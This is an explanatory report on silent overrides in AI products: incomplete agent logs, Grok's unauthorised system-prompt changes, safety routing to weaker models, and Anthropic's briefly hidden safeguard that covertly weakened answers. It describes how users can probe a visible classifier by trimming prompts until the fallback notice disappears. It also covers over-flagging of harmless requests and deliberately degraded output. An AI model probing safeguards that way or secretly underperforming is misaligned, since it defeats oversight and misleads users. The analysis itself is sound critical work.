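They also found a real case by accident in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one action per reply. If the model sends several actions, or one with an invalid setting, the harness rejects the reply and requests another, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Such a rejection is an override by an automated rule. In one set of 28 runs, the records of 19 were missing actions for this reason, though each record looked complete.

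### Making omissions harder

One remedy is to block an override until it has been recorded. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to refuse certificates that are not in a public log, which would force issuers to log them. Google's *Transparent Logging* explains that the issuer first logs a commitment to issue a certificate, so that the certificate itself can contain proof of logging. A hiring tool could similarly move a candidate only after the log has returned a signed receipt for the recruiter's instruction.

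This would be dangerous for an emergency stop, which must work even when the log server is down. It is safer to let any authorised person stop the system at once and to require the record before the system restarts. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes such a rule for agents that halt because their own monitoring has failed. The system assembles the evidence, and a named person adds a decision, a reason and its scope, then signs the whole record with a private key. This prevents the software from forging the signature and the person from altering the evidence undetected.

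A signed decision can still be a bad one, and anyone who steals the key can sign. Fernandez therefore allows for a rule that requires several signatures. When the rule required two, all 2,000 simulated attempts with a single stolen key failed. The rule should guarantee that result, so the test mainly shows that the code works.

Recording first also requires that nothing can bypass the recorder. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) send a robot's actions through one separate layer that also handles human overrides. That layer would be a natural place for a log, although the log would miss a worker stopping the robot by pulling out its power cable.

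Numbering the entries in a log exposes deletions. If record 2 disappears, the log jumps from 1 to 3, and the software in *aiAuthZ* reports the gap. But numbering doesn't expose an override that nobody logged, because that override never receives a number. Numbering would reveal more if the control that carries out an override also issued its number and the affected person received that number. An applicant whose letter included override number 2 could then ask to see that entry.

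An afternoon with no log entries could mean that there were no overrides or that someone had switched off the recorder. If the system has to write an entry every hour, even when there are no overrides to report, a missing entry reveals the outage. An operator can still record a false zero, but that is a specific false statement, which is harder to explain away than a gap.

A copy held by an outsider protects against later edits, but not against omissions if the operator decides what to send. To detect omissions, the outsider needs its own source of information. Dai and colleagues built one for agents. A separate process recorded the traffic between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's own in both directions. With all the rules fixed beforehand, the software caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false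 alarms on 84 clean records.

These are strong results from a narrow test, in which coding agents worked for at most seven minutes at a time. In an earlier, less accurate round, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had a single cause, which a further exception removed.

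Many overrides already leave a second record, kept by someone else. The AI company that supplies an airline's chatbot can see the requests the airline sends it, and an employer's mail server records when rejections went out. Zhao recommends naming a second record-keeper of this kind for every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. A mismatch still needs investigation. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail server shows four, but a person using the same account might have sent the fourth.

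### The changes to Grok's system prompt

Two incidents at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, show how little outsiders can check when a company holds all the records. Both involved the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. An unauthorised change to the prompt departs from the baseline the company chose, so each answer it alters is an override, often a silent one.

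In February 2025, Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The news report *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* says that xAI's engineering lead, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee, and that the company reversed the change once users pointed it out. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that an employee thought a prompt change would help and didn't ask anyone for confirmation. He also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them.

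The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The Decoder (2025) reported that the change led Grok to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had altered the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review process for prompts.

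xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on "every prompt change". It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported, a team to watch for problem answers around the clock.

Publishing the prompt on GitHub creates a good change history. Git links versions by their hashes, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can later show that xAI has altered earlier versions. But the published files are separate from the servers that run Grok, so an employee can change the prompt on the servers without changing the public history. The promised publication would therefore not have revealed the May change by itself.

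In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison found that this text had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. He called the company's manual process for updating the files inadequate and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Asking the chatbot for its prompt is no substitute for publishing it. When a user seemed to have extracted the prompt of the Grok 4 Heavy model, Willison noted that the model might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt in a web search.

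An outsider needs a reliable record made where the prompt reaches the model to establish which prompt is running. When an airline rents a model from an AI company, the AI company can make that record. xAI runs both the chatbot and the model, so no outside company sees the prompt unless xAI lets an auditor in.

xAI seems to have kept its promise for about six months, with gaps, and then stopped. It published a correction to Grok 4's prompt in July 2025, and in November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it regularly released the full text of its prompts. But in September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, gave 18 November 2025 as the last update to the prompt files. Several of its other projects showed changes from that August and September. Meanwhile the company had brought out new models, including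 Grok 4.6, which xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page lists on several cloud platforms in August 2026.

The prompts may not have changed for ten months, or xAI may have published them elsewhere, but neither seems likely. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. With Anthropic's archive, as with xAI's, readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

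### Privacy and retention

Keeping logs beyond the EU AI Act's six-month minimum helps people who learn of an override late, but the logs also contain CVs, private questions to chatbots and details of how employees work. A second, outside record kept to check the logs adds to the problem. The one Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. Zhao advises that a second record contain only the fields needed for the check, with limits on who can access it and how long it is kept.

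Removing an old entry breaks a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* keeps the entry and deletes only its sensitive content. It stores that content separately in encrypted form, and calculates the entry's hash from the decision and a fingerprint of the content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still verifies. In the hiring example, an auditor would see that someone removed a candidate at 11:05 but could no longer read the details. Police could use the same method when they have to delete the data from a search that a judge refused to authorise, while keeping proof that the search took place.

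*aiAuthZ* presents this as reconciling a person's right to erasure with an unbroken audit history. This works technically, but data protection authorities may not always accept it. If the erased content was short and predictable, such as a recruiter's number, someone could hash every possible value until one matched the remaining fingerprint. Adding a random value before hashing, and erasing it with the content, would prevent this. The operator must also put the recruiter's identity in the erasable part, or the log will permanently record each recruiter's disagreements with the tool.

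Erasure also destroys evidence. If the reason for removing candidate 4 has been deleted by the time she complains, the chain proves only that an override took place. An operator should keep the content for as long as people can still challenge the decision, and suspend deletion once someone does. While it keeps the content, it can restrict who reads it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry by default and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time, so an investigator could read the record of candidate 4 without opening the other 139 applications.

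## Telling users that a different model answered

Chatbot users don't see the system's logs, so if a safety check sends a user's question to a different model from the one she chose, she needs a notice in the product itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now promise such notices in many of their products, but OpenAI twice began rerouting requests before most users could easily see when it was happening.

### From request to label

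Suppose a toxicology student is using Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's recent models, and asks how a snake venom blocks nerve signals. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check each request along with everything else the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results. A paragraph in a PDF she attached could therefore set off the classifiers even if her question is harmless.

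Anthropic handles a flagged request according to which classifier flagged it. Biology requests go from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, and cybersecurity requests go to the even older Opus 4.8. If a request looks like an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic blocks it and no other model answers.

Companies that use Claude through its API must enable fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one for each category of risk. The substitute receives the same request. If the API was streaming the answer (sending the text as the model wrote it) when the classifier intervened, the substitute continues from the partial text, so the reader gets one answer from two models. Without streaming, the substitute starts over and the API leaves out the abandoned draft.

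Anthropic's own apps notify the user that the model switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. In the API, the response names the answering model and includes a marker at the handover, which gives the category of the refusal if there is one.

A developer can still get the label wrong. If the switch happens partway through a streamed answer, the opening message gives the name of the requested model, and the correct name comes later. The API may also send later messages in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Since no model has declined those messages, they carry no handover marker, and software that looks only for the marker will miss the switch. After a single flag, the apps also stay on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back.

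### ChatGPT's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced routing for moments of "acute distress". By 28 September, Nick Turley was describing a test that covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category. In the statement Willison reproduced, Turley said the system temporarily switched models for single messages, using either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. He compared this to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending harder questions to a reasoning model.

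OpenAI's statements confirm that it rerouted messages and explain why in broad terms. The claims about which models it used and what triggered the rerouting come mostly from users. The Decoder described users' reports of a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and of what appeared to be a second model for prompts that might involve something illegal.

The most detailed user analysis is by Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT using technical data that accompanied the answers, including a field showing that an automatic switcher was on and another naming the model that had responded. In one pair of prompts, GPT-5 answered a plain request to distil the last reply, but the safety model answered a similar request that began "That's amazing, Nexus" (Lex's name for the chatbot).

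This is fair evidence that the router switched models for some harmless messages. It does not support Lex's conclusion that any emotional or personal prompt triggered a switch, because the exchanges came from one person's conversations with one persona. The paired prompts are also a weak test because they differed in wording and came at different points in a conversation, so earlier messages could have influenced the result. Lex calls the router undocumented, but the analysis itself lists OpenAI's announcement of 2 September among the earlier policies. The evidence better supports the complaint that the routing went beyond what OpenAI had announced.

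Turley gave an assurance that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", but that may not be the model that wrote the answer the user is worried about. The system routes each message separately, including the question "Which model are you?", so a truthful reply names the model handling that question. If users are right that questions about the chatbot's own nature can trigger a switch, asking could even change which model replies.

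*GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, reports a message stating that GPT-5 had been used, although the menu still showed GPT-4o. If this is accurate, ChatGPT could already label individual answers in some circumstances. But the label contradicted the menu, and a user who looked only at the menu would have been misled.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the trace logs

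OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level in its safety framework that requires additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity.

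On 12 February, a paying user noticed that the coding tool had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user switched on detailed logging and posted a record of one completed response in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The record listed the responding model as a version of GPT-5.2. This finding is better supported than most of the user claims about ChatGPT, because OpenAI confirmed the rerouting and confirmed that request logs show the responding model. The override was still silent for most people, since a programmer could find it in a trace log only after suspecting it and knowing where to look.

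OpenAI was already working on notices. It wrote on its page about the safeguards that a test version of its command-line tool showed a message when a request was rerouted, and that all its other programs would do so within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user passed on what appears to be a company statement with the same plan. OpenAI therefore extended the notices after the rerouting had begun, but there is no good evidence that the Hacker News thread prompted it to do so.

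In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, but gave no source. OpenAI acknowledged that its system might occasionally flag legitimate work and said that it was still calibrating the classifiers, but its page does not mention a bug. A later commenter in *Ask HN* complained that the rerouting was back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. Either a bug or an overcautious classifier could explain this, so the bug remains unconfirmed.

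The same commenter quoted OpenAI's earlier announcement of its access programme for security work. In the quoted passage, OpenAI warned that developers "may be impacted by these mitigations" but did not mention that another model might answer, so even a customer who read it carefully might have expected a refusal or a delay.

OpenAI's checks also worked partly at the account level. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the access programme, and OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. Under an account-level check, a programmer flagged on Monday for scanning a network might get the weaker model on Tuesday for a question about fonts. She would need to know that the restriction applied to her account, because rewording the question would not bring back the stronger model.

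### What users are told now

By autumn 2026, both companies had published help pages that describe what happens to a flagged request. The companies often handle these requests differently. Anthropic's apps switch models by default. If users turn this off, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

OpenAI often runs an additional check instead. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the answer may pause and then continue, or may not appear at all. An earlier version of the page quoted a notice that let users retry with a faster model, with a warning that it might be less capable of handling complex requests. A user who accepts has chosen the substitute, so there is no silent override. OpenAI offered this option because its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more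 potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, which OpenAI conceded can create friction for harmless users.

OpenAI still uses automatic fallback. Its help page for Daybreak, the current name of its access programme for security work, describes a message stating that a request was routed to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. API customers get an error code instead of an answer from the fallback model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that they can temporarily lose access to the model after repeated flags. If a customer has not given each of its users an identifier, the whole organisation may lose access.

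| | Claude apps | Claude API | ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Another model answers by default; some requests are blocked | Refusal, or another model if the developer has set this up | Extra check, block or, for some security requests, another model | Error; possible temporary loss of access |
| Answering model named? | Yes, on the answer | Yes, in the response data | A message may state that a fallback model was used | No substitute answers |
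| Reason | Notice of the switch; help page lists the kinds of check | Category and explanation, though either can be empty | General mention of a safety check or cyber risk | Error code for cyber policy |
| Reporting a mistake | "Send feedback" | Support | Thumbs-down button where available, or support | Support, including appeals against loss of access |

The two API columns describe notices to developers. If an airline's chatbot runs on Claude, the airline's software receives the name of the answering model, and the airline decides whether to show it to passengers. Anthropic's promise that users will see a notice covers only its own products.

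### What a usable notice contains

A notice like this could help the student with the venom question: "Claude Opus 5 answered this message instead of Opus 5.5, because an automatic check linked it to toxicology. Opus 5 will also answer your next messages unless you switch back." Buttons beside it would let the student switch back or report a mistake.

The notice should name both models, because a user may not remember which one she had selected and may want to check the answer more carefully if it came from a weaker one. If the switch happened partway through the answer, a line in the text should show where. The notice should also show how long the switch lasts. The user doesn't need to act on a switch for a single message, but she may want to reverse one that lasts for the whole conversation, and she may have to appeal one that applies to her account.

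A broad reason is enough for most purposes. If the notice showed exactly which words triggered the classifier, people with bad intentions could use it to find wording that gets through. The category is much less useful to them, and Anthropic already gives it to developers. The student would also benefit from knowing whether her question or the attached PDF triggered the check. Otherwise she may rewrite the question several times to no effect.

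The notice should not accuse the user of anything. OpenAI states that a notice of an additional check does not by itself mean that the user has broken its rules. Its older wording, which some versions of its apps still used in June 2026, was that the user's conversations had "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological safety risk. Someone who has asked an ordinary question could easily read that as an accusation.

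Where users pay for each request, the notice or the bill should also show the cost. One commenter in usefulposter's thread called it "stealing" to charge for a worse model that he had not agreed to use. Anthropic charges for the substitute's answer at the substitute's rate, which meets part of this objection. But for some categories, including biology, it also charges for the blocked request, even if the first model had written nothing. Anthropic says this charge is meant to disrupt attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have the fewest false positives. If it wrongly flags a request in one of them, the customer can still be charged for two attempts to get one answer.

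A report button is useful only if the report identifies the event. OpenAI asks people who contact support to include the exact message, the model, the time and, if available, the request ID. Most users will not collect all this, but the company already has these details, so a button beside the notice could attach them automatically.

### When people stop reading notices

A common objection to such notices is that people ignore warnings they see too often. Research from other fields supports this, but also suggests that design makes a large difference. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of those decisions may have been right, because the software warned about risks the doctors had already considered.

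Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in *Alice in Warningland* that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the figures suggest that people don't ignore all warnings equally.

Doctors seem to follow drug interaction alerts more often when the software ranks them by severity. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals. One interrupted doctors in much the same way for every alert. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted doctors for moderate risks and showed minor ones without interrupting. Doctors followed 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other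 ways, and doctors at the hospital with ranked alerts had to comply with the most severe ones because they could not proceed otherwise. But doctors also followed moderate alerts more often when the software ranked them.

For fallback, a company could put an unobtrusive label on every affected answer and interrupt the user only when the switch could do harm. An interruption might be justified if the user asks about medicine doses, or if the substitute model is about to change files in a coding task. Unlike a browser warning, which fails if the user clicks past it, a label is useful even if people usually ignore it, because they can still check which model wrote an answer that looks odd.

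Grouping notices reduces their number further. When one flag moves a whole conversation to another model, a single notice at the start is enough, as long as each later answer keeps its label. A settings page could list all switches from the past month. There is less direct evidence for grouping than for ranking. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (Fitz et al., 2019) found that people who received their phone notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and less stressed than those who received them as usual. People who received none were more anxious. The experiment did not test whether batching helps people understand safety notices.

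The risk that users will tire of notices is therefore a poor reason to omit them, though it is a reason to design them carefully. OpenAI expected its cybersecurity rerouting to affect only a very small portion of traffic, so most users would rarely have seen a notice. Fatigue is a stronger objection for someone who often talks to a chatbot about personal matters and has messages rerouted every day. If most of those switches are false positives, the company should first improve the classifier, since people soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

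### Whether the law requires a notice

No EU or US federal rule appears to require a notice each time a chatbot switches models. Some laws may still apply when a company conceals a switch or promises one model and supplies another.

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since August 2026. They require providers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A ChatGPT user already knows this, and is still dealing with AI when one model replaces another. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form, but the mark need not identify the model.

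Article 50 also requires deployers to inform people who are exposed to an emotion recognition system. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so the rule doesn't cover a router that looks for distress only in typed words, which are not biometric data. It could cover a router that judged distress from the sound of a user's voice. The company would then have to disclose that the system was in operation, but not which messages it had rerouted.

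The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) is more promising. It covers contracts between businesses and consumers for digital services, including chatbot subscriptions. Under Article 19, a company may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company informs the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must generally give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract.

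Introducing a safety router could be such a change. A blog post that most subscribers never see probably doesn't inform them clearly. OpenAI could reply that it has to supply a safe service and that the router only maintained it. But even if the consumer wins that argument, Article 19 requires notice of the new system and arguably not of each later switch, since each switch is the changed service working as described.

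The directive also requires a service to match the contract. If a company sold access to a particular model and regularly supplied another, a consumer could ask it to fix this and might then be entitled to a lower price or to end the contract. These remedies are for a faulty service, so telling the consumer that a different model answered would not necessarily prevent a claim. Programmers who use Codex for work would usually have to rely on other law, because the directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession.

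In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Omissions can also be deceptive. Showing one model's name in the menu when a different model answered could plausibly qualify, since many subscribers pay for a choice of models. The company's best defence would be a clear disclosure, and a sentence in its terms of service might not be clear enough.

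Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a misled subscriber would have to rely on state consumer law or a contract claim. Lex suggests a similar claim under Australian consumer law, but this is a user's argument, and no court has adopted it in the ChatGPT case.

A company can also avoid much of this legal risk by promising less. If the menu offered only "Automatic" and the terms allowed any model to answer, a switch would mislead few people, but users still wouldn't know which model had answered. Consumer law is better at preventing false labels than at getting companies to disclose the model they used.

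### What developers have promised

The developers' own documents require more than the law does in some respects, but they mostly concern how a model should behave. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, and that giving a deliberately weaker answer while pretending to do its best is dishonest. A business may ask Claude not to reveal which model its product uses, but Claude should not deny being Claude.

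OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a similar rule. By default, a model should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Turley said ChatGPT's routing was meant to deliver answers in line with the Model Spec.

When one model replaces another, both can follow these rules and the user can still be misled. The first model has written nothing, and the second answers as well as it can and may have no information about which model the user selected. The software around them chose the substitute and the label. A promise that addresses this has to come from the company and cover the whole product. In the Model Spec, OpenAI makes one general promise of this kind, to be more open when it adapts its models' behavior in significant ways, but it does not specifically promise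 a notice for each switch.

Anthropic's help page is more specific, stating that "all fallbacks are transparent" and describing the notice and label that users will see. This commitment contrasts with Anthropic's earlier decision, later reversed, to hide some safeguards in Claude Fable 5 from users. Anthropic can change the help page at any time, but while the promise stands, the FTC could treat it as misleading under US law if the company switched models without the notice it had described.

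## Safeguards hidden from users on purpose

OpenAI's rerouting was silent mainly because notices came late or were hard to find. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with a safeguard it deliberately hid from users. It stopped hiding the safeguard about two days later, after an outcry among AI researchers. Its reason for hiding the safeguard still deserves an answer, because the same reason applies to any check that people have a motive to evade.

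### Two days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Most of these are visible to users because they fall back to the older Opus 4.8 and notify the user.

In the first version of the card, Anthropic also announced a safeguard that users would not see (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). It applied to requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as spreading training over many computers or designing AI chips. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective by altering the prompt or the model's behavior, without switching to another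 model or notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Each weakened answer was an override, because Fable 5 would otherwise have given a better one. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also work against the people most willing to break those terms.

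Critics objected to the secrecy and to where Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* noted that the announcement was on page 13 of the card, which had 319 pages by Willison's count. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the fuller statement that followed, dated 11 June. Anthropic apologised, called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time. API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. In that statement, Anthropic did not offer to tell users which answers the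 first version had already weakened.

Anthropic changed both the safeguard and the card, and recorded the changes in the card's changelog under 11 June. The revised passage describes only the visible safeguard and omits the 0.03% estimate, so readers need a copy such as Willison's to see the original announcement. A section on the model's welfare still mentions the first version and the repeated reasoning failures that early prototypes had caused. Anthropic could observe such side effects in testing, but a user who encountered one could not have identified the cause.

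Some press reports wrongly described the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that suspected distillation requests would now fall back visibly. But Anthropic's original card had already listed the distillation safeguard among those visible to users, and the revised card still lists it separately from frontier development. The mistake obscures who was at risk of a false positive. Distillation usually involves collecting a model's answers in bulk, whereas the hidden safeguard applied to questions about building models, which students and small companies also ask.

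The episode is separate from the government-ordered suspension of Fable 5, which was a halt to the whole model.

### Why a company might hide a safeguard

Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard. Suppose a rival company asks for help with a training system and gets a notice that Opus 4.8 has answered instead. It deletes half of the request and tries again. If the notice disappears, the trigger was probably in the deleted half. Repeating this ten times could narrow a thousand-word request down to one word. Real classifiers also consider context, so the search would be messier, but the rival could still learn whether each rewording had avoided the safeguard by checking for a notice.

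To withstand this, the developer has to flag many requests that only resemble the dangerous ones, including some that are harmless. If the safeguard is hidden, the rival always gets an answer and has to work out whether it is a bad one, perhaps only after running the code for hours. The developer can then flag a much narrower set of requests. Anthropic said this had allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

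The visible safeguards on Fable 5 flagged some harmless requests. On 10 June, the writer at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and triggered a switch to the weaker model. In its launch announcement, quoted by Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, so fewer than 5% involved at least one. That upper limit is far above 0.03%, but the figures are not directly comparable because one is a share of sessions, the other is a share of traffic, and the safeguards covered different subjects.

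Anthropic also warned that the change might cause more false positives for users while the company refined its classifiers (Fortune, 2026). This is plausible, but Anthropic has not published a comparison of hidden and visible versions of the same check, which would show how many false positives the secrecy had prevented.

The argument doesn't show that secrecy was necessary. In the same system card, Anthropic judged its visible cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A visible safeguard can therefore resist probing if the developer spends enough time on it and accepts more false positives. Anthropic also used visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where it considered the model's abilities dangerous, but hid the safeguard for a risk whose severity it called uncertain. The wish to launch quickly, rather than the seriousness of the danger, explains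 that choice.

Hiding the safeguard may also have been least effective against its intended targets. Anthropic had announced it publicly, so any rival that read the card knew to distrust Fable 5's advice on training models. A well-funded laboratory could test that advice or compare it with another model's, which a student with one computer and a deadline is much less likely to do.

### An invented example with 10 million requests

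A check with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags when real targets are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send 10 million requests and 1,000 of them are real targets. The check catches 90% of the targets, which is 900. It also wrongly flags 0.02% of the other 9,999,000 requests, or about 2,000. In total, it flags about 2,900 requests, or 0.03% of traffic, the same share as in Anthropic's estimate.

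The check wrongly flags only 0.02% of almost 10 million harmless requests, but these errors make up about two-thirds of all the requests it flags.

Anthropic's safeguard may have been much better than this. In the second column below, the check wrongly flags only a tenth as large a share of harmless requests, and there are three times as many real targets. The total number of flagged requests is nevertheless the same:

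| | Less accurate check | More accurate check |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Real targets | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Targets caught (90%) | 900 | 2,700 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 0.02%, about 2,000 | 0.002%, about 200 |
| All flagged requests | About 2,900 (0.03%) | About 2,900 (0.03%) |
| Harmless share of flagged requests | 69% | 7% |

A published figure of 0.03% therefore does not show whether the check is usually right or usually wrong when it flags a request. Anthropic also estimated that the affected traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but that does not show it either. The traffic could have come from a few rival laboratories or from a few university departments that ask about training models every day.

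If the safeguard is visible, outsiders can start to measure its errors. Users who get a notice know what they asked and why, so they can report mistakes or post them online. Researchers can send thousands of harmless questions and count the notices. When the Understanding AI writer repeated the question about protein later that week, Fable 5 answered it normally. It's not clear whether his complaint led to the correction, but he could see the error and check that it was gone.

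If the safeguard is hidden, researchers have to judge whether an answer is worse than it should have been. Language models can give both good and bad answers to the same question, so one poor answer is weak evidence of a safeguard. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves a programming task in 80% of attempts and the safeguard reduces this to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 80 attempts with the safeguard and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But the version without it, Mythos 5, was available only to Anthropic's chosen partners.

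Anthropic was better placed, since it could log every flag and have staff review a sample. But secrecy also deprived the company of information, because a user whose code runs slowly will probably blame the model, the computer or herself, and won't report a false positive. And staff who see only her request may be unable to tell whether she works for a rival or is writing a thesis.

### What users and researchers lose

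*Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a personal blog post by mkotlikov, makes the objection that applies most directly to users. People who see that a safeguard has blocked them by mistake can find another way to do the work, but they can do nothing about a mistake they cannot detect. The post adds that training a small model for one's own product uses many of the same techniques as training a frontier model, so a request often doesn't show the project's scale.

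*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* extends this to AI safety research. It acknowledges that Anthropic's stated target was narrower than AI research in general, but argues that the border between frontier development and other work is blurry, and that Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests. If so, people trying to make AI safer were among those most likely to receive weakened answers.

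Anthropic's argument rests on the number of false positives, whereas the critics are mostly concerned with the harm each one does. Suppose a visible version of the check in the example flags 20,000 harmless requests instead of 2,000. If each notice delays the user by five minutes, users lose about 1,700 hours in total. If each of the 2,000 hidden false positives leads a user to spend two hours looking for a fault in the wrong place, they lose 4,000 hours. The times are invented and the result could go the other way, but a company that wants to justify a hidden safeguard needs to estimate both totals.

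Researchers who test AI models had a different problem. They often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and need to know what they are measuring. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computing tasks, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic explained that in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, Opus 4.8 finished the task because of a safety refusal. Readers can take that into account because visible switches to another model can be counted. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have had only the lower score.

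The distortion could have been worst in tests of how well AI systems can do AI research. Outside teams run such tests partly to learn whether AI might soon speed up its own development, the danger Anthropic cited as its reason for the safeguard. A team testing Fable 5 in its first two days might have received weakened answers and underestimated that danger.

Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", meaning that it does not serve the person using it. Anthropic's constitution supports a milder version of this criticism. It includes a rule against secretly weakened answers, and Anthropic's hidden safeguard imposed much the same result from outside the model.

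In Anthropic's defence, it disclosed the policy before anyone discovered it, and critics could object within hours because the card described it. But the disclosure was only general. Programmers who had read page 13 would have known that Fable 5 might weaken some answers about training models, but not which ones, so they could have doubted every answer on the subject. Those who hadn't read it would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

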